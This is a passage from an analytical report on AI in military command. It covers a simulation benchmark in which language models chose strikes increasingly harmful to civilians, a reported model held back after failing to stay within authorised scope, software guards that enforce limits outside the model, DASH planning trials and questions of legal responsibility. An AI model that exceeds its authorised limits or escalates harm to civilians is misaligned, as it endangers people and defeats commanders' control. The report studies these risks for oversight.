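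The models also chose strikes that were more harmful to civilians as the conflict went on. Drinkall gave each type of dual-use or civilian target a casualty figure based on three past attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The figures are rough, but the trend matters for preset limits because a short test before deployment could miss behaviour that appears later. Gemini also chose about 80% more dual-use strikes when the same scenario was set in the Middle East instead of the South China Sea, though most other regional differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

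There are good reasons not to treat these rates as predictions. Half the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and Drinkall did not compare the models with people. Companies have since released much newer models. The benchmark also counts attacks on unlawful targets, not how often a model exceeds a commander's written limits. Reuters relayed more direct evidence from a Wall Street Journal report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026). OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to the report.

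Passing a test doesn't prove that a system will stay within its limits either. A system that breaks its limits on 1% of missions has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 300 test missions without a breach. An armed force could therefore see a clean test record and still have around ten breaches in its next thousand missions. This estimate also assumes that real missions resemble the tests, which an enemy will try to prevent.

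A force can enforce some limits outside the model. In Drinkall's simulation, a few lines of code could have removed the five civilian strikes from the model's options, so it could not have chosen them whatever its preferences. For the drones in the valley, a separate and much simpler program could block any weapon release outside the area, after two hours, or after three attacks. The program could do this without interpreting the mission, but it would need a reliable position and clock, and jamming can corrupt satellite navigation.

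Such a program cannot enforce a limit on target type as easily, because it relies on the detector to identify buildings and vehicles correctly. If the detector misclassifies a crane lorry as a launcher, the program will allow the attack. A limit on purpose is even harder to enforce. Engineers can most reliably enforce limits on area, time and number, but these only contain the damage from a bad choice of target. The limits that would prevent such a choice depend on the machine's judgement.

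Meaningful human command also has an internal tension, because Hepworth and colleagues want a machine that stays within its limits, but their example of success is a machine that exceeded one. If engineers reward a system for overriding its limits when the mission seems to call for it, they can't expect those limits to hold absolutely. It would help if commanders marked which limits the machine may exceed with good reason, such as a travel time, and which it may never exceed, such as the edge of an attack area. Separate software could then enforce the second kind.

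### Trust in one direction

Five of the six military organisations that Hepworth and colleagues compare list mutual trust as a principle of mission command. They agree with Bunker that machines can't meet it, because a vehicle can't return a commander's trust. They argue that "functional confidence" in the machine may be enough, provided that the machine is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

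For some purposes, this is probably right. A lieutenant who doesn't trust the colonel may fear blame and so hide a mistake or wait for orders. A machine has no career to protect, so engineers can have it report every deviation. Soldiers have also long relied on things that can't trust them back, such as parachutes and artillery shells.

But trust in a subordinate covers more than reliability. A commander expects a good lieutenant to notice when an order has become foolish or unlawful and to object, because they share training and a sense of what would be disgraceful, and because the commander has seen the lieutenant in difficult situations. Test results can justify confidence that a drone will recognise a launcher under conditions like those in the test. They are much weaker evidence of what it will do in a situation that nobody thought to test, which is where subordinates under mission command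 are supposed to use their judgement.

Commanders can therefore use machines within preset limits without mutual trust, but they lose one of the main arguments for doing so, because mission command's success with human subordinates is not good evidence that it will work with machines. A commander who relies on preset rules should leave as much room for error as any planner would.

### What American rules require

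The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 as deputy secretary of defense. As of March 2026, its latest revision was from January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies throughout the Department of Defense (Department of Defense, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023).

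Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It does not ban any particular weapon. According to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

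This wording does not clearly rule out limits set in advance. A commander who carefully chooses the area, duration and target type has exercised judgement over the use of force, and could argue that the level of judgement was appropriate. Annett and Giordano complain that the directive calls for human involvement without explaining how to achieve it. The vagueness is useful because the appropriate level differs between a gun that shoots down missiles and drones over a town, but it also makes it hard to tell when a commander has broken the rule.

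The directive covers decision support only indirectly. Software that only nominates targets falls outside the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon because it does not engage them. An officer who fires a missile at a target the software nominated must still use appropriate care. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, and that this would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions.

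The rules may be changing. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 told the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The directive is department policy, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

American targeting doctrine addresses decision support more directly, because it covers the whole process of choosing targets. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a revision to this doctrine, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 without announcing it. A new chapter on the future describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. The chapter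 also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing current practice rather than the future systems covered in the chapter.

A supplier can try to set limits too, as Anthropic did when it refused to drop its contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. A company may know its model's weaknesses better than the commanders who use it. But it does not see individual missions and can't easily check what happens on classified networks. The armed forces can also look for a supplier with fewer conditions. Many people would object to a company deciding how a democracy fights, though refusing to sell a product for one purpose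 gives a company much less control than commanding an army would. Such terms could rule out whole categories of use, but they can't replace an order that sets limits for a specific place and time.

### The talks in Geneva

International rules are at an earlier stage. States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons. Its expert group has moved from the phrase "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues.

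"Context-appropriate" leaves about as much room for interpretation as "appropriate levels" does in the American directive, but it describes "control", whereas the directive refers to judgement. A commander who sets limits and then loses contact has exercised judgement, but it is harder to claim that they control what follows. Supporters of meaningful human command could reply that the limits are themselves a form of control. They may be, in the engineering sense of regulating a system, but they don't allow anyone to stop a particular attack.

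In November 2026 the convention's review conference agreed that the expert group should develop an instrument within two years and recommend whether it should be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, so a few states can block the rest, and some observers suggest negotiating elsewhere. That might produce a stronger text, but quite possibly the countries that make many of the weapons would not join.

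The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that it wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could cause problems for meaningful human command, because Hepworth and colleagues accept that people may not always be able to predict what a machine will do, and propose to shape its choices with constraints and preferences instead. They would presumably say that its behaviour is predictable enough if it stays within tested bounds. Negotiators would have to decide whether the rule requires each choice of target to be predictable or only requires the weapon to stay within set limits.

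The negotiations concern weapons that identify and engage targets with little or no human oversight, which would probably include the drones in the valley. They would probably not cover software that proposes the same launchers as targets to an officer, even if the officer approved every proposal after 20 seconds.

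## What commanders and staffs do when machines prepare the options

Much of the work of a military headquarters has long been preparing options for the commander, so software that prepares those options could change officers' daily work even if a person still makes every decision to attack.

### What a staff does

No commander can keep track of the enemy, the weather, the fuel and the state of every unit alone, so a staff divides this work among sections such as intelligence, operations and logistics. Suppose a commander has to protect a port from enemy launchers in a valley. The intelligence section estimates how many launchers there are and where they may go next. The logistics section knows that the commander's rocket battery has twelve rockets and will get no more until tomorrow. The operations section works out two or three courses of action, which are outline plans for the commander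 to choose from, and turns the chosen one into orders.

Each section also keeps a running estimate, a current judgement of what its part of the situation allows. An article in War on the Rocks calls the running estimate the basic unit of staff work, and says the Army has found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because staffs show them unrefined data. For example, a count of twelve rockets is data, and the estimate drawn from it is that the battery can attack at most twelve launchers before tomorrow.

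Software has made the most obvious progress with routine work. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon AI task force, says his team built an agent with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division. An agent is a program that carries out a series of steps for its user, and this one cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Another of the team's tools cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. These figures come from the head of the team that built the tools, and they measure time, not the quality of the work.

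### Agent Network and Army Cyber Command

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon announced a much broader project called Agent Network. The Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, says it runs "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The contractors include Palantir and Lumbra, a newer company led by military and intelligence veterans.

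The Pentagon says Agent Network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Even if that is true, a commander could have little to decide, because the agents determine which options the commander sees.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports two doubts about such agents. Vishal Sikka, former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, argues that a language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each piece of text it handles, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This is a bigger problem for a model working alone than for an agent that can pass a fuel calculation to an ordinary program. The second doubt, which is harder to answer, comes from a Pentagon security official not working on Agent Network, who said people across the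 department were building their own agents and thought governing them all would be nearly impossible. An officer might then receive an option without being able to tell which agents contributed to it.

Army Cyber Command, which runs, defends and attacks computer networks, is trying to keep closer track of its AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), the command's Task Force Lexington has been building agents for particular jobs since April 2026, starting with a handful such as data engineer, and has now mapped out a full team of agents to defend networks. Each agent has the same work role as a human. Ceder reports in Military Times that a governance board decides, task by task, whether an agent may proceed without a person checking. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said in October that a person was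 still in the loop for all the work.

Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months. People check the agents' work daily. If his figure is right, each daily check on such a task has to cover about three months of an officer's work, so the checkers can presumably look closely at only a sample. The board's approach is still useful because the board can withdraw permission for one task without switching off everything else. It also suits work that agents repeat often, where people can count the mistakes, but a battle plan is much harder to judge this way.

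### The DASH experiments

The best-known evidence that software can make such plans comes from the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments. The Air Force held three of these two-week trials in Las Vegas in 2025. In each, programmers worked next to battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation.

The April trial concerned the fairly narrow question of which actions against something on the battlefield are permissible, possible and desirable. Four company teams and one Air Force team wrote tools for American and Canadian battle managers, according to ExecutiveGov (2025). Breaking Defense reported a "seven-fold" gain in speed (*AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment*).

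In July the task was to match a weapon and an aircraft to a target. Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said the software produced ten options in roughly eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* cites his example that the software might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor on a cloudy day. ExecutiveGov adds that the software was about as accurate as people overall, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70% to 90%.

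Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, reports that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to a single problem. In practice, officers would look at the few that the software ranked highest, so the ranking would matter more than the number of options.

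In the September trial, the most ambitious, six company teams and one Air Force team worked with American, British and Canadian operators on whole courses of action. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled Navy ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account by Henley, reports that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

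War on the Rocks takes "viable and tactically valid" to mean essentially that a plan could work given constraints such as fuel and the make-up of the force. The Air Force itself evaluated the plans. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) explains the scoring rules or says whether the judges knew which plans came from software.

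The comparison sets the best tool against typical people, and the tool's reported time of under a minute excludes preparation. Before the trial, the company behind the tool had converted all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat this work whenever new information arrived in an awkward form.

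The trials, however, deliberately put the people at a disadvantage. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the trials, told Breaking Defense that he wanted to put them under stress and outside their normal training. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and some forgot or misremembered parts of it. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The 48% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how well experienced planners handle familiar problems, though in war tired people do have to deal with unfamiliar ones.

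The trial probably wasn't a good test of whether the software would repeat the July mistake about clouds, either. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include weather, so the organisers announced some of its effects manually, such as a closed airfield. Software could score 97% under those conditions and still choose the wrong sensor for a cloudy day.

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the software's output as "about 80% solutions", a good foundation that still needed work. This is consistent with the 97%, since a plan can be workable but incomplete. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out.

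A commander also needs only one good plan. If a team produces three options, and each independently has a 48% chance of being viable, there is an 86% chance that at least one is viable. If software produces ten options, and each independently has a 97% chance of being viable, there is a 26% chance that at least one is not. In both cases someone has to tell the viable options from the others, and the trial did not report how well people did that.

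In 2026 the Air Force held another trial with a mixed crew led by a member of the Space Force. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments are moving towards ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to what a commander faces, but a score of 97% on them would be much harder to interpret.

### "The machine said it was okay"

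*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how Army officers used AI software in two exercises in July 2025, whereas DASH mainly measured what software produces. In both exercises, the officers could use Donovan, a system from the American company Scale AI. Donovan ran the language model GPT-4o in at least one of them.

In a Pacific wargame at the US Army War College, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players discovered 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the plan had anchored the team, meaning that the players judged everything afterwards against it, and that they nearly lost the game as a result.

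The other exercise asked students to propose American policy after a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the students nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan, but a facilitator noticed the omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't do abductive reasoning, which means coming up with a plausible explanation or possibility that past cases don't supply.

That conclusion is much too strong for the evidence. The students also missed Taiwan, which doesn't show that people can't reason abductively. The facilitator seems to have noticed the omission because earlier classes had raised Taiwan, so he too was relying on past cases. The exercise also involved only one model, and companies have since released far more capable ones. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. The wargame is stronger evidence, because the remark about the machine shows a person deferring to a plan after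 its flaw was known. But there was no comparison team, so a plan from a confident colonel might have had the same effect.

Pfaff takes nearly the opposite view of abduction. In his monograph, he describes helping people form and test explanations as one of the most useful things AI can do for a headquarters. He imagines software that flags a group of armoured vehicles as oddly spread out. The soldiers guess that the vehicles may be a feint, or may be protecting something valuable nearby, such as air defences. They then have the software look for radio signals or supply lorries that would fit either guess. Having software find anomalies and gather evidence while people supply the explanations may be better than asking it for a finished plan, but the example is hypothetical, and his study proposes a framework instead of reporting an experiment.

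Pfaff's argument about trust applies directly to DASH. People can check a label such as "tank" against a picture, but they can't check a plan that way. The outcome may not show whether the plan was good either, because the best available plan can fail and a plan based on a meaningless pattern in the data can succeed. Pfaff would therefore judge the whole arrangement of people, software and data by how well it fits the situation, meaning whether it makes the battle easier to understand, helps people form plausible explanations, and improves their decisions as results come in.

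DASH made planning more like identifying tanks, because the organisers set the problems and judges could mark each answer. Under those conditions, the software did very well. Donovan failed on resource limits, a kind of constraint that the best DASH tool handled after its makers had prepared the data. The two results are fairly consistent, since software seems good at combining constraints that somebody has carefully given it and less dependable when nobody has, as with the resources in the wargame or Taiwan in the policy exercise.

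Staffs could use the time they save to look for what the software's plan leaves out. If the software produces a plan in one minute, officers can spend ten minutes looking for flaws in it and still finish well before a team that takes 19 minutes to plan by hand. Wilcox and Metcalf also want officers to think about a problem before they ask the software. This may reduce anchoring in the same way as having a reviewer record an opinion of an image before seeing the machine's label.

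### Whether authority moves up or down

If everyone in a force can see the same information, lieutenants can act more often without asking permission, but generals can also take over more of their work. Military writers disagree about which is more likely.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* (Matei and Reed, 2025) makes the case for relying on junior officers. It cites research suggesting that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. It therefore argues that software should condense the reports going up the chain of command and send down only what each unit needs. In its example, a Ukrainian captain near Bakhmut sees a single relevant alert, about armoured vehicles that have halted three kilometres away, and requests a strike within moments while headquarters continues to study the rest of the battlefield.

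The captain acts quickly, but on information that others have filtered for him. If the software left out a report of refugees on the same road, he has no reason to ask about it. Matei and Reed also concede that the new visibility could tempt senior commanders to micromanage every tactical decision, as they did from helicopters in Vietnam.

A remark by Lieutenant Colonel Ruben Rangel, an officer working on the Army's Next Generation Command and Control, shows both possibilities. He says that every level of the division can reach the same shared data and that the division's commander gets "the rawest, most up-to-date data" (Osborn, 2026, *Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War*). A general who has raw data about every platoon is well equipped to direct them individually.

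*Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (Hinote, 2024) proposes a way to combine central direction with local freedom. Hinote, a retired US Air Force general, suggests that commanders train "command algorithms" through thousands of simulations and send them to subordinate headquarters when fighting starts. If the enemy then cut the radio links, subordinates would still have a model of what the commander wanted that was far more detailed than a written order.

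An algorithm that already has the general's preference for each situation would keep a force coherent, but it's doubtful that this would be mission command. A short statement of intent leaves gaps that subordinates fill with their own judgement. The algorithm would fill them with the general's judgement, which would centralise decisions even without radio contact. Hinote describes the system as centralised development and decentralised execution of intent. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* objects to similar formulas because even the Russian army, whose command style is rigid and centralised, leaves execution to subordinates. Mission command differs in that subordinates also make decisions.

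Despite that reputation, Russia's forces have reportedly been introducing a system, Svod, that aims to let lower levels respond faster. It combines reports from drones and other sensors into one picture for commanders and forward units. One motive for Svod was that Russian officers could not make timely decisions in individual engagements. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst cited by Project Ploughshares, finds it less centralised than some of the systems that the United States and other Western countries have tried to build.

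Svod therefore gives little support to the view that shared data inevitably pull authority upwards, but it doesn't refute that view. A system that gives a lieutenant better information could also give a general a better view of the lieutenant, and the design doesn't determine which use prevails. An army could test this by counting how often commanders give orders directly to units two levels below them, before and after it adopts new software. None of these writers offers such a count, so both predictions remain conjecture.

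### Centaurs and minotaurs

A related dispute is about whether people or machines should have authority over the other. Some writers call a team in which a person directs machines a centaur, and one in which a machine directs people a minotaur. The names refer to which part is the head, since a centaur has a human head on an animal's body and a minotaur has a bull's head on a human body.

Few armed forces would openly build a minotaur, a team in which machines direct humans, but one could develop gradually. Matei and Reed cite Robert Sparrow and Adam Henschke's warning that people who trust reliable software too much could end up under its command in practice, even if they are formally in charge. Planning may also be easier to automate than fighting in rubble, in which case software would do more of the planning while soldiers still did the dangerous physical work.

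Hinote's proposed division of decisions contains some of each. He offers it as a set of hypotheses and expects some of them to be wrong.

| Who decides | What they decide |
|---|---|
| People | Whether to go to war; whether to use lethal force and within what limits; whether to stop early; whether an algorithm is misbehaving |
| Machines, with a human veto | What counts as a target; which weapon to use against it |
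| People and machines together | Which strategy or tactic to choose; whether to adopt a change |
| Machines | Whether conditions have changed; which responses to suggest |

In this arrangement people set the limits, as they do in a centaur team. Within those limits, the machine identifies the targets and assigns the weapons unless somebody objects, so a rocket crew would mostly carry out a machine's choices. Whether the veto keeps people in charge depends on how easy it is to use. An officer who has to justify every refusal in writing but can accept a proposal with one click will follow the software's proposals most of the time.

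Commanders may be justified in simply passing on the software's plan for some tasks. Software that assigns evacuation vehicles may save more of the wounded than a tired dispatcher would, and the drivers lose little by following it. This is harder to justify when soldiers must risk their lives or kill, because they usually want to know why, and a commander who only passed on the plan may not be able to tell them.

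Hinote's approach also needs people who can recognise when an algorithm is departing from the commander's intent and correct it during the fighting. He admits that this requires a deep understanding of that intent. Officers have normally gained it by planning with the commander, which they will do less if the algorithm does the planning.

### What a smaller staff might lose

Once software does part of the work, armed forces will be tempted to cut staff. A War on the Rocks article supports limited cuts. A smaller headquarters needs less equipment and sends out fewer signals, so it is harder for an enemy with drones and long-range rockets to find. The article proposes cutting mainly people who produce information and keeping most of those with the expertise to challenge that information. It recommends that the Pentagon try this in one headquarters first.

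The most obvious loss from cutting staff is redundancy. If three officers can run the supply plan and one is killed, the other two carry on, but a staff with only one such officer can no longer do that job. A network failure does similar damage to a staff that can't plan without software. But one strike could kill all three officers if they share a tent, so a small headquarters that is hard to find could be safer than a large one with spare people. These arguments rest on plausible assumptions. War on the Rocks gives no measurements of how well reduced staffs hold up, which is a good reason for its trial.

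A smaller staff also has fewer people who might object to a plan. Suppose, for illustration, that each officer has a 30% chance of spotting a flaw, independently of the others. At least one of five officers would then spot it 83% of the time, compared with 51% for two officers. But if all five read the same summary from the same software, they may miss the flaw for the same reason, and keeping five would help much less. Researchers have measured people's tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice in simple recognition tasks, as in the West Point experiment. For staff planning, the only evidence in this report comes from one team in one wargame.

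Officers gain experience partly by assembling information, so the plan to keep experienced people and cut those who do this work would deprive junior officers of some of that experience. A captain who has spent a year reconciling supply reports knows which units exaggerate their shortages, and ten years later may notice that a polished plan depends on a report from one of them. This loss would take the longest to show up, because for the first few years staffs could rely on officers who are already experienced.

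In a small example from Army recruiting, the Army built a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star that tells recruiters, for instance, which waiver an applicant needs. MeriTalk reports that it reduces the demands on senior recruiters and station commanders. That is useful, and much of what they were explaining was probably tedious, but junior recruiters also have fewer conversations in which they hear how senior ones think about awkward cases.

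Nobody cited here has measured this loss in military staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf say that users' critical thinking will erode as they grow dependent on AI, and War on the Rocks warns that staffs may lose the habit of planning without it. Both are predictions and could be wrong, since a captain freed from formatting slides might spend the time arguing about plans with a colonel and learn faster. An armed force could check by having some staffs plan without software every few months and scoring their plans, as the Air Force did in Las Vegas. It would need to start before the officers who learned to plan by hand retire, or it would have nothing to compare the results with.

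## Who answers for a machine-assisted engagement

In the Army War College wargame, a player defended a flawed plan by saying the machine had said it was okay. An officer whose real plan had killed the wrong people could not expect a court-martial to accept that defense. It is less clear who should answer for those deaths, partly because people use "responsible" in at least five senses.

### Five senses of "responsible"

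Suppose an officer approves a strike on a vehicle that software has labelled a missile launcher. The vehicle is actually a crane lorry, and the strike kills the driver.

| Kind of responsibility | What an accuser must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| For a task | That the job was this person's | A duty to explain and put things right |
| Moral blame | That the person did wrong and could fairly have been expected to do better | Guilt, and other people's condemnation |
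| Criminal liability | Every element of a defined crime, usually including intent or knowledge | Prison |
| Accountability within the service | That the person fell short of what the service expects | Reprimand, retraining or loss of command |
| Responsibility of the state | That the state's forces broke an international obligation | Apology, compensation and changes in practice |

Approving strikes was the officer's job, so she has to explain what happened. Whether she deserves blame depends on what she could have found out in the time she had. She probably committed no crime, since she believed the lorry was a launcher, but her superiors could still reprimand her for not opening the original image. Her state may owe the driver's family compensation even if nobody did anything bad enough to punish.

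The US military punished nobody over the *Vincennes*, either after the 1988 inquiry or after Admiral Crowe acknowledged in 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters. In 1996 the US government agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability.

The Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote treats responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has, and deciding and leading as things a commander does. Software can take over much of the deciding without changing the commander's responsibility, authority or accountability.

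### Command responsibility

Command responsibility is the legal doctrine that holds commanders liable for subordinates' crimes they should have prevented or punished. The best-known version is Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. To convict a military commander under it, prosecutors must prove that:

1. Forces committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime.
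2. The commander had effective control of those forces. Rank is not enough, because the commander must actually have been able to prevent the crimes or have them punished.
3. The commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known that the forces were committing them or about to.
4. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or stop the crimes, or to report them for investigation and prosecution.
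5. The crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

A captain who hears that his platoon is shooting prisoners and does nothing is clearly responsible. Responsibility is harder to judge when the commander is far away, because it depends on how much he could have done. In 2016 the International Criminal Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician, of crimes that his militia had committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because they thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops in another country.

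The doctrine of command responsibility fits machines badly because it requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A drone that mistakes a lorry for a launcher has no intent or knowledge, so it has committed no crime for which its commander could be liable. Counting drones as "forces" would not solve this, and nobody can punish a drone or send it for trial. The commander's effective control is also doubtful if the drone acts faster than anyone can stop it, although the commander could have chosen not to release it.

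The doctrine still applies when a human subordinate commits a crime. If an officer deliberately sets a program to select civilians, and the general finds out and lets it continue, the general may be liable for the officer's crime. If a commander learns that his drones keep attacking buses and sends them out again, the doctrine may not be needed, because he now knows what his order will do and could be liable for giving it.

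The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, but customary international law contains a version of command responsibility that also applies to them.

### The duty to take precautions

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is more useful for machine-assisted attacks. Most of its duties fall on the people who plan an attack or decide on it. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible. They must also respect proportionality, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians where circumstances permit. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

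An investigator can ask what the people who prepared the attack did to check the target, regardless of whether a sergeant or a program nominated it. The investigator does not have to find a subordinate guilty to ask this.

Most of the argument will be about "feasible", which roughly means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. A captain with eight seconds to respond to a missile can check very little, while a planner working on tomorrow's strikes can check a lot more, and software may widen the gap. If an officer can open the original images in ten seconds, or have a program search a thousand target files overnight for old photographs, it is hard to argue that those checks weren't feasible.

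A force may also have caused its own shortage of time, for example by reducing the number of reviewers or demanding more targets than they can check. It would be odd if a shortage the force created excused it. The officer at the screen might have done everything feasible for her even though the people who planned the campaign had not done everything feasible for them.

A failure to take precautions is a breach of international law by the state. It can help to prove that an individual committed a crime, but it is not automatically a crime in itself.

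Military doctrine fills some of the gap between the two, since commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter from an American military studies centre in Hawaii, Filler gives the example of a navy captain who is asleep in her cabin when her crew negligently causes a collision. The US Navy relieves her of command anyway. Filler explains that the service removes captains who fail to build a crew that can act responsibly without constant supervision.

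This rule carries over to software fairly easily. The Navy could relieve a captain for badly preparing her crew to use a targeting program without deciding whether the program intended anything. But the example shows only that the Navy can hold an absent captain to account by removing her from command, not that she is morally to blame for the deaths. A service can also decline to apply its own rule, as the *Vincennes* case suggests.

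### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that machines could cause wrongs for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias called this the responsibility gap in a 2004 paper of that name, which concerns machines that learn from experience. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Together their arguments run roughly as follows:

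1. It is fair to blame a person for a killing only if that person could foresee and control it well enough.
2. When a machine chooses its own targets in ways that nobody can fully predict, neither its designers nor its commander have that foresight and control.
3. It makes no sense to blame or punish the machine.
4. So for some killings, there is nobody whom it would be fair to blame.
5. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.

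Sparrow argues that using autonomous weapons is unethical because no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. The designers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and the more autonomous it is, the less they control it. The commander who sent it out did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer.

One reply is that a chain of human decisions always exists, because people designed, tested, bought and released the weapon. Filler similarly argues that any accountability gap comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions, not from the technology. Rifles and cruise missiles never had intentions either, and the people who used them answered for the results.

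The people in the chain contributed to a death, but that doesn't show that any of them is to blame. Suppose the engineers tested a drone carefully, the commander chose a sensible area, and the drone attacked a lorry because of a rare pattern of shadows. Everyone may have done their job well. But a careful soldier can also shoot a civilian because of a reasonable mistake, and few people conclude that armies must not use soldiers. Sparrow could answer that we can at least ask a soldier whether the mistake was reasonable. This is a real difference, but it doesn't seem large enough to support the fifth premise by itself.

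The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Suppose a commander lets drones make 200 attacks, and the drones are wrong 5% of the time. She can't foresee which attacks will be wrong, but she can expect about ten to be and decide whether the operation is worth that. It seems fair to hold her responsible for accepting those ten. Filler goes further and argues that a commander may not use a system if nobody can reliably understand it in the circumstances. On that view, the system's unpredictability makes the commander culpable. Matthias would say that a machine that keeps learning is always somewhat unpredictable, so Filler needs to explain how unpredictable a system must be before a commander may not use it.

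Another reply is that commanders can accept responsibility in advance. Pigeau and McCann regard acceptance as the source of responsibility, and a commander could sign a statement taking responsibility for whatever the drones hit in the next two hours. That commander would then have to explain the results and might lose the command over them. But accepting the consequences doesn't make the commander guilty, just as agreeing to pay for any window a child breaks doesn't make a parent guilty of breaking one. The promise also has little effect if the service never enforces it.

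The last reply is to spread responsibility among the people who designed, bought and authorised the system. Santoro argues in the Modern War Institute article that the armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed established procedures in good faith would bear a different kind of responsibility from one who ignored a known fault. Filler holds developers responsible for foreseeable design limits, operators for their judgement in context, and commanders for authorising the system's use.

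This seems right in principle but would be hard to carry out. A court-martial normally can't try a company's engineers, and a manager who bought the software five years earlier may have left. As Filler warns, dividing an attack into many technical steps can also let everyone involved feel that they contributed to a process instead of helping to kill a person. An armed force could reduce this problem by naming one person to answer for each important setting, such as the threshold for showing a detection.

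The gap in moral blame is therefore probably narrower than Sparrow thought. It covers errors that neither good testing nor careful thought would have revealed. A much more ordinary problem is that somebody was at fault and nobody makes that person answer for it.

### The nearest operator and the distant commander

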